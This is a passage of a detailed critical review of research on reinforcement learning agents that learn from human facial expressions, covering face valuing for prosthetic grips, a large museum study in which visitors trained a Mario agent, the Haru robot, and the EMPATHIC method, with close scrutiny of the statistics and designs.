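The agent with the gesture needed about half as many key presses as the agent with only the grip, and about as many as the agent with the object's size. The agent with the object's size took the fewest steps per episode and, once trained, no longer needed any signal from the user, while the agent with the gesture still did. The evidence is thin, with three runs of 15 episodes per agent, and in one run the gesture did not reduce the number of steps. Still, it suggests that a single deliberate yes-or-no signal can produce much of the benefit that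 Veeriah and colleagues attribute to the face.

This is the nearest thing to a replication of face valuing. No other group appears to have repeated the grip experiments with faces.

### Separating the value of a face from the choice of action

Sarsa learns a separate value for every action. The face-valuing agent has seven actions, five grips and two directions of movement, and each has its own set of 9,201 weights, for a total of about 64,000. The agent has to learn what a smile means for each action. Veeriah therefore built a second version with an actor-critic method, which divides the learning between an actor and a critic.

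The critic learns a single value for each face, v(s) = w · φ(s), regardless of the action. The actor chooses the actions. Both learn from the critic's error:

δ = r + γv(s′) − v(s)

If an action leads to a better facial expression than the critic predicted, δ is positive and the actor becomes more likely to repeat that action in similar circumstances. If the expression gets worse or the user presses the button, δ is negative and the action becomes less likely.

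The actor's only input is the critic's current estimate, a single number for how promising the face looks, rather than the 9,200 facial inputs. It can learn to do one thing when the number is high and another when it is low, such as moving forward or changing grip. Veeriah notes that this is enough only for certain tasks, such as those with two choices or a range between two opposites, like driving forward and backward at different speeds.

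Veeriah tested this version with new objects in every episode. The face-valuing agent took less time than the agent without facial input, both with one experienced user (p = 0.005) and with five people who had never used the simulator or the method (p = 0.02). The result with the novices is the best evidence that face valuing can work for more than one person.

Five people is still a very small sample. If each novice contributed one pair of results, a test that only counted which agent was faster could not give a two-sided p-value below 0.0625, even if the face-valuing agent was faster all five times. The lower p-value of 0.02 depends on the t-test's assumption that the differences between the agents are normally distributed, and five values are too few to check this. The agent without the face was also at the same disadvantage as before, because its information about objects never became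 useful.

Veeriah also concludes that the learned value functions transfer across tasks. The reasoning is that a user's smile means the same thing whatever the machine is doing, so a critic trained in a simulator could later guide a real arm or a car. But the experiments counted each new object as a new task. The goal, the actions and the penalty stayed the same, and the agent had no information about the object, so its learning problem hardly changed between episodes.

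A researcher could test transfer by training the critic on the grip task, pairing it with a new actor in a different task, such as steering a cart, and comparing it with a critic that starts from zero. Transfer is plausible but not guaranteed, because a value function predicts future presses under a particular task and policy. A slight frown might come before one press in the grip task and before ten in a task where mistakes are harder to undo. The critic might still rank faces correctly in the new task, but its predictions would be wrong until it had learned from new presses.

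### Is the smile an evaluation or a command?

Veeriah and colleagues stress that they use facial expressions to evaluate the agent's behavior. Other systems use expressions as controls, where a designer might decide, for example, that raised eyebrows turn a wheelchair left.

The agent in the grip task nevertheless behaves much as if it were being controlled. In *Reinforcement learning with human advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2020) distinguish feedback, which concerns past actions, from guidance, which concerns future ones, and they call guidance an instruction when it suggests a single action. A smile in the grip task fits both descriptions, because it signals approval of the grip the agent has just chosen and also makes the agent move forward. A neutral face works like a "next" button.

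The agent learned the meaning of the smile, but that doesn't settle the question, because a machine can also learn the meaning of a command. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* (2019) describes a robot that starts without knowing what a person's instructions mean and learns their meaning from evaluations of its actions. In simulations with an ideal teacher, adding such instructions to the evaluations sped up learning by 80% in an object-sorting task.

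Removing the face after training would be a more telling test. An agent that had used the face to learn the user's preferences could carry on without it, but the face-valuing agent could not, even with an object it had grasped a hundred times. As Cui and colleagues point out, its policy depends only on the face and ignores the state of the task. It has learned to recognize approval but not which grip suits which object, so it still depends on the user for that.

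The title of Veeriah's thesis refers to a similar case, that of Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans answered correctly only when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer. People tensed up as the taps approached the right number and relaxed when Hans reached it, and he had learned to stop at that moment. Veeriah argues that face valuing goes further, because Hans learned only when to stop, whereas the agent learns how satisfied the user is. That is true of the method in general, but in the grip task the agent needed to learn little more than when to stop changing grips.

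Depending on the user makes a prosthesis more flexible, since someone may want to hold the same cup by the handle today and by the rim tomorrow. An agent that waits for approval adjusts at once, while one that had memorized a single grip per object would need new training. But the user has to supervise every grasp.

Pilarski and Sutton place human signals on a scale from reward to full instruction and argue that the middle deserves more attention. Their example is a prompt that tells a prosthesis to switch functions but lets it choose which function to switch to. A smile that means "go ahead" falls somewhere near that prompt on the scale. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) describes face valuing as the second of four stages in training a machine. The machine first has only rewards, then learns to predict them from faces and other cues, then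 uses those predictions to learn simple commands, and finally builds more abstract commands from these. In the grip experiments, the second and third stages seem to have merged.

If the smile works as a command, the right standard is other ways of signaling "this grip" or "next grip" to a prosthetic hand, such as a muscle twitch or a switch, rather than a slow comparison agent. Facial expressions would have to be faster, less tiring or more reliable than these.

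### From the screen to a real arm

None of these experiments used a physical prosthesis, and no participant was reported to wear one. Veeriah and colleagues expected people to react more strongly to a real robot than to shapes on a screen, which would make their faces more informative. They called for experiments with robots to measure the benefit.

A real arm would also bring difficulties. People look down at the object they are reaching for, so a fixed webcam might lose the face at the important moment. The eyebrows and mouth also move when the user talks or eats. On the screen, a wrong grip led only to one press and a short trip back to the station, but a real hand could knock over a cup before its wearer had time to react.

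Each set of facial inputs came from a single image, so the agent could not recognize a nod or any other expression that unfolds over time. Veeriah proposes using neural networks to learn such patterns from video, but these would probably need far more examples than 15 grasps provide.

Veeriah also acknowledges that the experiments assumed users would produce facial expressions. As evidence that people do this with machines, he cites research on drivers, including a study in which Abdić and colleagues (2016) filmed people using a voice-controlled navigation system and found that their faces predicted their satisfaction better than their speech did. This supports the idea that people's faces reflect how well a machine is performing. But drivers whose navigation system misunderstands them have more reason to react visibly than people whose artificial hand takes half a second too long to pick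 up a cup.

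## A museum study with 561 participants, replayed offline

The face-valuing experiments had one experienced user and five novices. Li and colleagues studied a much larger and more varied group of 561 visitors, aged 6 to 72, at NEMO, a science museum in Amsterdam. Each visitor spent up to 15 minutes teaching a program to play a version of Super Mario Bros. while a camera on the screen filmed their face.

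The agent learned only from key presses. The researchers falsely told about half the participants that their facial expressions would also train it. They analyzed the faces afterwards to test whether software could predict which key a person was pressing, and whether an agent could have learned from those predictions instead of the keys.

### Teaching Mario

In this version of the game, called Infinite Mario, the character has to run to the right past pits and monsters. Finishing a level earns 100 points, and each coin or dead monster earns 1. The player loses 10 points for dying and 0.01 for every time step. The agent learned through TAMER rather than from this score, with one key worth +1 and another worth −1. At each step it chose whichever of 12 combinations of running, jumping and sprinting had the highest predicted feedback.

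A good trainer can do this in fifteen minutes. The study's first author trained an agent on the first level ten times, and it averaged 120 points after 12 attempts. According to earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, an agent using Sarsa needs about 500 attempts to reach similar performance.

The visitors came in groups of up to four, usually families or friends. Each person trained a separate agent at a separate table, facing away from the others. Nobody practiced beforehand, because the researchers worried that people would get tired of making faces.

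The study had four conditions. In the control condition, participants used the keys and saw a chart of their agent's past scores. In the facial expression condition, the researchers also asked them to look happy when they pressed the positive key and sad when they pressed the negative one. The competitive condition instead added a leaderboard with the first names, scores and ranks of everyone in the group. The combined condition had both the instruction and the leaderboard.

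The researchers excluded 63 people. Five had no parental consent, three had never played Super Mario Bros., one lost the internet connection and one quit after five minutes. The other 53 had misunderstood the instructions, interrupted their relatives, or got stuck and alternated rapidly between the two keys. The facial analysis omitted 31 of the remaining 498 people because of problems such as covered faces, talking and chewing gum. These exclusions make sense for the study, but a public product would have to cope with people who talk, chew gum or misunderstand the instructions, so it would probably be less accurate than the study's figures suggest.

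### Key presses and scores

In all four conditions, feedback increased at first and then fell steeply. *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2016), an early summary of the same study, reports that even at its peak, feedback was given on an average of fewer than 60 out of every 200 steps. Some of the decline may have been deliberate, since participants could press the space bar to stop training and watch the agent play.

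This decline was the researchers' main reason for studying faces. It shows that the agent would benefit from another source of feedback, but not that the face can provide one. The researchers measured facial movement only around key presses, so their results don't show whether people's faces stayed expressive after they stopped pressing keys.

Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015) found in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* that people told to make faces pressed the keys about as often as people who weren't. They had expected the instruction to distract people from pressing. The leaderboard made people press slightly more, but the effect was very small (r = 0.10 without the instruction and 0.06 with it, where the maximum is 1), and only the effect without the instruction was borderline significant (p = 0.05).

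The effects on the agents' scores are less clear. In the 2015 analysis, agents did a little better with the leaderboard and a little worse with the instruction, but none of these differences was significant (p between 0.20 and 0.30). A year later, a different analysis of the same experiment found that competition significantly improved learning (p = 0.035) and that the instruction harmed training by female participants, especially girls under 13 (p = 0.008).

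In the 2020 article, the researchers also sorted agents by the highest level they usually reached. That level is itself a result of the training, and sorting by it removes much of the variation in scores, so a small difference between conditions can look more reliable than it is. The finding about girls is also one of many that the researchers could have obtained by dividing participants by age, gender and level. Confirming it would require a new experiment, though young children plausibly find it hard to make faces on command while playing.

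### What made faces move more

The researchers measured expressiveness by calculating how much each of 512 facial landmarks moved over the period from one second before each key press to one second after. They averaged the results for each person and compared the conditions.

People asked to make facial expressions moved their mouths more than the control group did. When there was a leaderboard, this instruction also increased movement in the upper cheeks and forehead. The leaderboard increased movement across almost the whole face, whether or not people had been asked to make expressions. The only significant difference between the leaderboard-only and instruction-only groups was around the eyebrows, mostly the right one, where the leaderboard-only group moved more.

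The broad pattern is more convincing than the details. At each landmark, the researchers tested horizontal and vertical movement separately and combined the two p-values:

p = √(pₓ² + p_y²)

They counted a landmark as significant if the result was below 0.05. This is not a standard way to combine p-values. If the two directions were independent and there was no real difference, a landmark would pass with probability π × 0.05² / 4, about 0.2%. That is strict for one landmark, but with 512 landmarks, about one would pass by chance in each comparison. Neighboring landmarks move together, so chance results would tend to appear in patches, such as one around an eyebrow.

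The researchers also say they chose the two-second window partly because the differences between conditions were largest there. This makes the differences look bigger than they would in a window chosen in advance.

More facial movement also doesn't necessarily provide more information about the agent. For example, a child who has just dropped below a sister on the leaderboard may grimace at the ranking, whatever Mario did. The next step was therefore to test whether the movement was related to the feedback.

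### Guessing the key from the face

Li and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from the same two-second clips whether the person had pressed the positive or the negative key. Software first warped every video frame so that the face had the same average shape, then converted the frame to a 96-by-96-pixel grayscale image.

The network had two parts. A convolutional network, which slides small filters over an image to detect local patterns such as edges and creases, summarized each frame as 2,048 numbers. A recurrent network then processed the frames in order, keeping a memory of earlier ones, so the system could respond to a smile as it formed. The face-valuing agent could not do this because it used single images.

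The warping may have made the task harder. It moves the facial landmarks to the same place in every frame, so when someone smiles, the corners of the mouth don't rise in the warped image. The network had to detect smiles from other changes, such as creases in the cheeks or visible teeth, and couldn't directly use the landmark movements that differed between the conditions.

The researchers divided the participants into five groups, trained the network on four groups and tested it on the fifth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every group. Each time, the training and test data came from different people. This makes the test demanding, because the network can't rely on having learned how a particular person looks when annoyed.

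| Condition | People after exclusions | Positive presses recognized | Negative presses recognized | Total accuracy | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 109 | 62% | 69% | 66% | 50% |
| Facial expression | 100 | 65% | 73% | 70% | 51% |
| Competitive | 135 | 75% | 70% | 73% | 50% |
| Combined | 154 | 79% | 75% | 78% | 51% |

In every condition, the network did significantly better than random guessing (p < 0.001). Even in the control condition, where nobody had a reason to make faces, its predictions were right about two-thirds of the time. This is the study's best evidence that spontaneous expressions contain information about feedback. The leaderboard alone led to higher accuracy than the instruction alone, so making the task more exciting may be at least as useful as asking people to be expressive.

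Random guessing is a low standard, however. The figures for random guessing imply that about 58% of presses were negative in the facial expression condition and about 58% were positive in the combined condition. A program that always predicted the more common key would therefore have been right about 58% of the time in either condition, without using the faces. The average of the two recognition rates is a fairer measure because chance is always 50%. This average is about 66%, 69%, 73% and 77% for the four conditions, which leaves their order unchanged.

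The differences between conditions are harder to interpret, partly because the researchers report no significance tests for them. They also seem to have trained a separate network for each condition, since the random guesses follow a different ratio of positive to negative presses in each. If so, the network for the combined condition learned from 54 more people than the one for the facial expression condition, and some of its advantage may come from the additional data. Training every network on the same number of people would show whether it does.

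The clips contained about 207,000 presses, or more than 400 per person. That is roughly one every two seconds, and since people pressed most often early on, many of the two-second clips must overlap. If someone pressed the positive key and then the negative key a second later, the two clips shared half their frames but had opposite labels, which limits the accuracy any network could reach. The overlap also means that the 207,000 clips contain much less independent information than the same number of separate clips would.

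A program that guessed the trainer's key presses from the game alone would have been a useful comparison. The researchers had recorded everything needed for this test, but they don't report one. Most trainers probably press the negative key when Mario falls into a pit, and the game data already records the fall. If the game data predicted the key presses as well as the face did, the camera would add little.

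### Replaying the training with different feedback

Li and colleagues used offline replay to test how well an agent could learn from guesses that were right 78% of the time. They had recorded what Mario encountered and did at every step, and when feedback arrived. They trained new agents on these recordings and changed only the feedback.

| Feedback in the replay | How the researchers produced it |
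|---|---|
| Original key presses | The recorded presses, with TAMER's weights for timing |
| Binary key presses | The same feedback reduced to positive or negative |
| Predicted feedback | The network's guess from the face, positive or negative |
| Random feedback | Positive or negative with equal probability |

Suppose TAMER gives one step 80% of the credit for a negative press and the next step 20%. The original feedback for these steps is −0.8 and −0.2, but in binary form both become −1, which removes the information about which step was probably to blame. Two quick positive presses for the same step could add up to almost 2 in the original feedback, but would count as 1 in binary form. The binary key presses are therefore equivalent to a facial network that predicts only the sign of the feedback and is always right.

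The researchers saved the agent's policy after every 200 steps of replay, up to 2,800 steps, and tested each saved policy in 20 games. The agent chose its own actions in these games, although it had learned from actions that another agent had chosen.

In the control, facial expression and competitive conditions, agents trained on predicted feedback did only slightly better than agents trained on random feedback. In the combined condition, they averaged about 10 points, compared with about 20 for agents trained on binary key presses. Mario's death ends the game and subtracts 10 points. Ignoring coins, monsters and time, an average of 10 points means finishing about two levels in ten games, and 20 points means about three. The researchers call the two scores close and conclude that learning from faces alone is possible. That conclusion is fair for the combined condition, but even the agents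 trained on perfect binary feedback usually died on the first level.

Random errors only weaken a signal, so it is surprising that 73% accuracy in the competitive condition helped so little. A few hundred guesses per person may have been too few for the errors to average out, or the errors may have been concentrated in certain people. If the network were right 96% of the time for one trainer and 50% for another, its average would be 73%, but the second trainer's agent would be learning from noise. The researchers don't report accuracy for individual participants or whether agents did better when their trainers were easier to read.

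The increase from 73% to 78% also seems too small to explain the change from almost no benefit to half the score of perfect binary feedback. Some of that change may be due to chance, since the researchers report no statistical test for the learning curves. The combined condition also involved different people, who taught their agents in different ways.

### Why the scores fell during training

With all four types of feedback, the agents' scores rose quickly and then fell. Li and colleagues attribute this to how they saw participants teach Mario in the museum. Participants first taught him to run to the right, the easiest way to finish a level. Some then tried to teach more complicated behavior, such as picking up a mushroom, which earns no points. To do this, they had to discourage running right for a while, so Mario would stop or turn back.

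The agents that learned from the original key presses later recovered, but those that learned from binary key presses didn't. The researchers conclude that the strength of the feedback matters as well as whether it is positive or negative, and suggest a network that predicts both.

Such a network might help, but the binary feedback lost some information about timing, which a more detailed reading of the face might not recover. A simpler experiment would keep the recorded weights and take only the sign from the face. Any remaining difference from the original key presses would then come mostly from wrong guesses about the sign.

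The mushroom example also shows a problem with judging the agents by game score. If a child wants Mario to collect mushrooms, an agent that learns to do so may score lower than one that ignores the child and keeps running. For research on learning people's preferences, it would be more informative to ask participants which agent they preferred, or to compare how well each agent predicted key presses it hadn't learned from.

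### What happens between key presses

The network classified faces only at moments when the person had pressed a key, so it did not have to detect whether or when the person had made a judgment. It labeled each face positive or negative and had no category for a face that expressed no opinion.

A live system using this network without keys would have to label every moment as approval or disapproval, even when people were scratching their noses, glancing at their relatives or watching with blank faces. Such moments would far outnumber clear reactions, and the system's accuracy on them could be much lower than 66%.

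In the replay, the predicted feedback stopped whenever the key presses did, so the study can't answer the question that motivated it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone still needs to test whether faces help when there are no key presses, or when an agent uses faces and key presses together.

As a first step, they could have trained the network on their existing videos to distinguish clips with a key press from clips without one. They could then have checked how often it detected a reaction late in the session, when people rarely pressed a key. To check whether those late reactions were accurate, they would have needed another source of judgments, such as participants watching the recording afterwards and rating Mario's actions.

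### Learning from another agent's experience

In the recordings, an agent learning from key presses controlled Mario. An agent learning from the network's guesses would have behaved differently. Suppose the network mistakes a grin for displeasure just after Mario jumps over a pit. An agent learning live from these guesses might stop jumping and fall into the next pit. The trainer would react, and the agent might correct its mistake. In the replay, Mario jumps over the next pit as he did in the museum, so the trainer never sees the mistake.

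Live learning could therefore turn out better than the replay, because people would notice errors and respond to them. It could also turn out worse. The replay has a steady supply of sensible behavior because the trainer's key presses were accurate, while a live agent that misread its trainer from the start might get stuck at the first obstacle and never reach the later parts of the level. People's expressions would change too, since watching a bad agent for 15 minutes might amuse, bore or annoy them.

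The combined condition had the best result, but its feedback was the least implicit. The researchers asked participants to make a happy or sad face while pressing a key with the same meaning, so both signals were explicit. Participants in the control and competitive conditions weren't asked to pose, but they were still teaching on purpose and had just decided whether Mario deserved praise. Their faces may have been easier to read at that moment than the face of someone who is only watching.

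### Why the researchers did not run it live

Li and colleagues say that interpreting faces accurately in real time was too difficult in a museum, where they had little control over the surroundings. After training their network, they considered a second experiment in which people would train an agent with their faces alone. They call this experiment "prohibitively expensive" while basic problems remain unsolved. Their main example of such a problem is that people smile for many reasons unrelated to the agent.

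Processing speed is no longer an obstacle to a live experiment. Unrelated smiles are still a problem, but a replay limited to key presses can't measure how much they interfere with learning, which is a good reason to run the experiment live. It wouldn't need another 561 people. Even a few dozen could show whether agents trained from facial reactions learn anything at all, which remains the biggest uncertainty.

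### The group's later work with a social robot

Guangliang Li's group has since moved from video games to Haru, an expressive tabletop robot. A 2022 conference paper by Wang, Chen and colleagues, *Shaping Haru's Affective Behavior with Valence and Arousal Based Implicit Facial Feedback*, again uses facial feedback, this time based on how pleasant and how intense a person's feelings appear. A publication list from Ocean University of China, where Li works, includes another 2022 paper on implicit feedback for Haru and a 2025 paper on using it to shape a chatbot version of the robot. These papers are about the robot's emotional behavior, so the user's mood can be part of the goal, as with the companion robots for children.

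In a live experiment from 2024, reported in *Autonomous Storytelling for Social Robot with Human-Centered Reinforcement Learning*, the group (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues) had 20 university students teach Haru how to tell them stories. The students acted out four emotional states: happy, sad, neutral and surprised. Haru recognized the state from the student's face and chose a combination of speed, tone, movement and story type. The reward, +1 or −1, came from the student's explicit approval or disapproval rather than from the face.

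Haru used the user's facial expression to identify which situation it was in, and explicit feedback to learn whether it had responded well. This resembles face valuing, except that the expression showed a mood that the story should suit, not the user's opinion of the agent's choice. Zhang and colleagues chose explicit rewards because these directly reflect the user's preferences.

With 24 storytelling styles and four emotional states, Haru had 96 combinations to learn about in at most 100 interactions. By the last quarter of training, almost all the feedback was positive. On a five-point scale, the students also rated this version's storytelling 1.31 points higher than that of a version that could learn only which type of story to tell and always spoke in the same flat way. We can't tell from the ratings how much of this difference came from learning, because people might prefer any expressive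 storyteller to a flat one. The change in feedback is better evidence that Haru learned what the students wanted, but it learned this from their explicit approval and disapproval.

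## Paid observers who were not asked to teach

The museum visitors were teaching on purpose, and the software read their faces only just after they had chosen a key. Cui and colleagues wanted reactions from people who were not trying to teach. They gave each watcher a financial stake in an agent's success, filmed the watcher's face, and said only that they were recording reactions "for research purposes". Their method, EMPATHIC, uses a game with known rewards to learn how facial reactions relate to reward, then applies what it has learned where the rewards are unknown.

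Cui and colleagues believe their system, EMPATHIC, was the first to try to learn from people without asking them to teach or react. The preschoolers in Gordon's study were not trying to teach either, but their robot was learning how to keep them happy and engaged, while the agent in EMPATHIC has to infer what the watcher wants it to do.

### A hidden reward function

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. Besides the states S, the actions A, the reward function R and the discount factor γ, it includes a rule T for how likely each action is to lead from one state to another and a distribution d₀ of starting states. Cui and colleagues define learning from implicit human feedback by changing this list to

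⟨S, A, T, R^H, X^H, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩

R^H is the hidden reward function of a human, H. X^H is the set of things the agent can observe about that person, such as a few seconds of video. Ξ gives the probability of each observation x, given what the agent has done and what the person wants:

Ξ = Pr(x | states and actions so far, R^H)

The agent's goal is to earn the highest return under the person's reward function, R^H, which it can't observe. This problem resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent has to act without seeing the whole state, like a robot that doesn't know what is behind a door.

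A camera might record 30 images a second, out of sync with the agent's actions, so nothing in the data links a frown to a particular move. The state must also include everything that affects the person's face, even if it has nothing to do with the task. Cui and colleagues assume that the person's reward function stays the same, but that reactions can change as the person's expectations change. The person may gasp at the first crash and not react to the tenth, even though the reward for both is the same.

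Nobody knows Ξ, so Cui and colleagues estimate a reaction mapping in the reverse direction, from reactions to rewards. In the first stage of EMPATHIC, the observers' pay is meant to make R^H match the known reward function R, so that each recorded reaction has a correct reward label. A neural network learns the reaction mapping from these labeled recordings. In the second stage, someone watches an agent whose rewards are unknown, and the network estimates those rewards from that person's facial reactions.

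The labels depend on what an event was worth, not on the watcher's expression. Unlike a fixed rule that counts every smile as +1, the network can learn that a grin is weak evidence of a gain if people often grin when they lose money.

The mapping doesn't receive the task's state or the agent's action, so Cui and colleagues can use the same mapping for different tasks. But without that information, it can't learn that a smile after a crash means something different from a smile after a success.

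### A taxi that earned the watcher's pay

The training game, Robotaxi, showed a yellow bus driving around an eight-by-eight grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. Every other move was worth 0. The map held at most two objects of each type, and when the bus reached one, another appeared elsewhere two steps later. An episode lasted 200 steps.

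Each point was worth a dollar. Participants received $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease a vehicle for each of three episodes. After each episode, the researchers added or removed chips according to the score, and at the end participants exchanged their chips for a gift card. Participants chose which vehicle to lease, and although the choice affected only the vehicle's appearance, Cui and colleagues hoped it would make people care more about the result. Before watching, participants drove the vehicle in a practice session so that their reactions wouldn't change because they were still learning the rules.

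The vehicle did not learn during these episodes. It chose at random between three plans, each of which pursued one type of object and treated the other two as obstacles. It chose again after every pickup and had a 10% chance of choosing again at every step. It usually seemed to have a purpose but sometimes abandoned it, which the researchers expected to provoke stronger reactions. Because the three plans were equally likely, the vehicle produced plenty of bad events as well as good ones.

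The 17 participants were 18 to 28 years old, with an average age of 20. Most were computer science students, and 13 had studied artificial intelligence in classes or in some other way. This group is too narrow to support conclusions about people in general. Each participant watched alone in a quiet room with nothing else to do, which are favorable conditions for reading faces. They also knew that a camera was recording their reactions, which may have made them more expressive than they would be at home.

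### Could the researchers read the faces?

Before training a network to infer rewards from facial reactions, the six authors tested whether they could do it themselves. Each watched one shortened episode from every participant, with the participant's face shown next to the game. Colored blocks hid what the objects were, and each author ranked the three colors from most to least rewarding. The vehicle's movements helped little because it pursued all three types of object.

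Cui and colleagues scored each ranking with Kendall's tau. Three objects form three pairs, so

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / 3

The score is 1 for a perfect ranking, 1/3 if one pair is in the wrong order, and −1 for a reversed ranking. Random rankings average 0.

The six authors averaged 0.209, meaning they ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. This average was not significantly better than chance (p = 0.078). The best author scored 0.569, or about 78% of pairs, with p = 0.004, which is below the threshold of 0.0083 after correcting for six tests. The others scored between −0.176 and 0.294, and none was clearly better than chance.

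Cui and colleagues conclude that the faces contain enough information to rank the rewards, but that people differ in how well they can use it. One successful reader is enough to support the first claim if the result wasn't luck, and the correction makes luck less likely. The low average is still a useful warning. Most of the readers did little better than guessing after watching a person's face for most of an episode, even though they had designed the experiment and were looking for reactions.

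### When people reacted, and how

While guessing, the authors noticed seven gestures that seemed helpful: smiles, pouts, raised eyebrows, frowns, nods, head shakes and eye-rolls. Two of them then went through the videos without seeing the game, marking where each gesture began and ended and whether it looked positive, negative or neutral. The authors did not measure how well the two annotators agreed, because they needed the labels only to aid training.

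Comparing these labels with the game gave an estimate of reaction times. Nods tended to follow good events and frowns tended to follow bad ones, most often by about 1.5 seconds. This is much longer than the delays Knox and Stone assumed for key presses in their car task. Across all gestures, reactions were likely to begin between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it.

Some of the early reactions were probably anticipation, since a watcher can see the bus heading for a parked car. Others may have been late reactions to the previous event, and the timing alone isn't enough to tell the two apart.

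Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but did not strongly correlate with either good or bad events. Cui and colleagues say this contradicts several earlier studies that treated smiles as positive feedback. They include face valuing among these, although that method learns what a smile predicts instead of assuming it. The finding is a serious problem for the fixed rules used by Broekens and by Arakawa and colleagues, at least when people have not agreed to smile as a signal.

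Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be specific to their experiment. A cartoon bus crashing into a car can be funny even at a cost of five dollars, and people might smile less at a robot that breaks their dishes. The finding also concerns smiles considered separately from other movements. A smile with a nod may mean something different from a smile with a shake of the head, and a network that receives both smiles and head movements as input can learn any difference.

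The annotators' labels also showed little difference between reactions to losing $1 and losing $5. An agent that can't tell these apart may choose the worse of two bad options. Suppose hitting a roadblock loses $1 and hitting a parked car loses $5, but the agent has learned the reverse. If every route to a passenger is blocked by either one parked car or two roadblocks, the agent will hit the car and lose $5 instead of $2. In a home, a similar mistake might be breaking a vase to avoid scuffing two chairs.

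Because only the passenger had a positive value, the experiment can't show whether people react differently to small and large gains.

### From video to three probabilities

Cui and colleagues tried to train a network directly on video. It combined a convolutional network with a recurrent one, much as Li and colleagues had done with 498 people, but it learned only how common each reward was. Cui and colleagues suspect they had too few recordings and too little time to tune such a large model.

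They therefore used existing software, OpenFace 2.0, to measure facial action units and head pose. For each frame, 18 numbers recorded whether action units were active and 17 recorded how strong they were. Another set of numbers described how the head had moved over the previous 50 frames. The system then merged short runs of frames by keeping the highest value of each number, so that a brief frown would not disappear in an average.

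A random search chose the length of the time window. The best model used the merged frame at the moment of the event and the 12 that followed, but none from before it. The final mapping therefore excluded the reactions people sometimes had before an event, and it could not evaluate an event until the window ended.

The network's output was a probability for each of the three rewards: +6, −1 and −5. During training, it minimized the loss

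L = −log p(true reward) − λ₁ log p(true sign) + λ₂ ‖a − o‖

Here a stands for the gesture labels the annotators assigned, and o for the network's predictions of those labels. The search gave λ₁ = 2 and λ₂ = 1.

The middle term penalizes mistakes about the reward's sign more than mistakes about its size. Suppose the true reward is −1 and the network gives it a probability of 0.3. If the network assigns 0.5 to −5 and 0.2 to +6, the probability of a negative reward is 0.8, and the first two terms add up to 1.20 + 2 × 0.22 = 1.65. If it assigns 0.5 to +6 and 0.2 to −5 instead, the probability of a negative reward is 0.5, and the two terms add up to 1.20 + 2 × 0.69 = 2.59. Without the middle term, both predictions would have the same loss.

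The last term trains the network to also recognize the gestures and whether they look positive, negative or neutral. With so few recordings, a network can easily memorize accidental details, such as how one participant was sitting when the bus hit a car. Learning to recognize nods and frowns as well pushes it toward features more likely to matter in other episodes. The network needs the gesture labels only during training. The version with action units, head movement and gesture labels had a lower average loss on test data than versions that lacked any one of these.

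The network had no category for a reward of zero. Cui and colleagues trained it only on moments when the bus had hit something, so it can estimate how good an event was, but the agent has to use information from the game to determine whether anything worth reacting to has happened. Li and colleagues' network had a similar limitation.

### From reactions to a reward function

The agent is given the values of the three types of object, +6, −1 and −5, but not which type has which value. It keeps a probability for each of the six possible assignments.

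Let m be one of these six rankings, q the type of object the bus has hit, and x the watcher's reaction. There are two ways to write the probability of all three together:

P(q, x, m) = P(q | x, m) P(x | m) P(m)

P(q, x, m) = P(m | q, x) P(q | x) P(x)

Cui and colleagues assume that the ranking alone does not change how often each reaction occurs, so P(x | m) = P(x). Setting the two expressions equal and canceling P(x) gives

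P(m | q, x) P(q | x) = P(q | x, m) P(m)

Since P(q | x) is the same for every ranking, each update only needs to multiply each ranking's old probability by P(q | x, m) and rescale the six results to add up to 1. The network supplies P(q | x, m). For example, if ranking m gives parked cars a value of −5 and the bus has hit one, P(q | x, m) is the network's probability for −5.

The assumption about P(x | m) is doubtful in live learning, because an agent that mostly hits passengers will see more happy faces if passengers are valuable than if they are not. But the update has another possible justification. If the three rewards were about equally common in the training data, the network's probabilities are proportional to how likely each reward is to produce the observed reaction, as Bayes' rule requires. The rewards may have been about equally common, since the bus's three plans had equal chances.

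In a made-up example, the bus hits a passenger and the network gives probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. The bus then hits another passenger, and the watcher reacts the same way. Finally, it hits a parked car, and the network gives 0.2 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.5 for −5.

| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | Start | After one passenger | After two passengers | After the car |
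|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | −1 | −5 | 16.7% | 25% | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| +6 | −5 | −1 | 16.7% | 25% | 32.9% | 26.5% |
| −1 | +6 | −5 | 16.7% | 15% | 11.8% | 15.9% |
| −1 | −5 | +6 | 16.7% | 15% | 11.8% | 6.4% |
| −5 | +6 | −1 | 16.7% | 10% | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| −5 | −1 | +6 | 16.7% | 10% | 5.3% | 2.8% |

No single reaction was clear, but after three of them the correct ranking is much more probable than the others. With six reactions to passengers like the first one, the probability that passengers are worth +6 would rise above 95%.

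The top two rankings differ only in how bad the other objects are, so reactions to passengers can't distinguish them. An agent that has learned to pursue passengers and avoid everything else will get few reactions that could help choose between the two.

Multiplying the probabilities also treats the reactions as independent, which they may not be. For example, a watcher might grin at everything, and the network might always assign the grin probabilities of 0.5 for +6, 0.3 for −1 and 0.2 for −5. If the bus hits all three types equally often, every ranking receives the same total evidence, so the grins don't favor any of them. But an agent that is learning live chooses what to hit. If it happens to hit a parked car first, it will rate parked cars as the best target and drive into another. The watcher will grin again, making the agent more confident that parked cars are best.

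Cui and colleagues tested how well the update could recover from a bad starting belief. They drew reactions at random from the held-out recordings and started from six sets of prior probabilities. The agent eventually found the true ranking in four of the six cases. The hardest case started with a 90% probability for the ranking that swapped the two penalties, which is expected if reactions to −1 and −5 look alike. They recommend starting with equal probabilities unless there is a good reason not to.

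### Three tests of the mapping

Cui and colleagues tested the mapping on new episodes, new people and a new task, but not on new people and a new task together.

| Test | Watchers | Task | Did the agent act on the reactions? |
|---|---|---|---|
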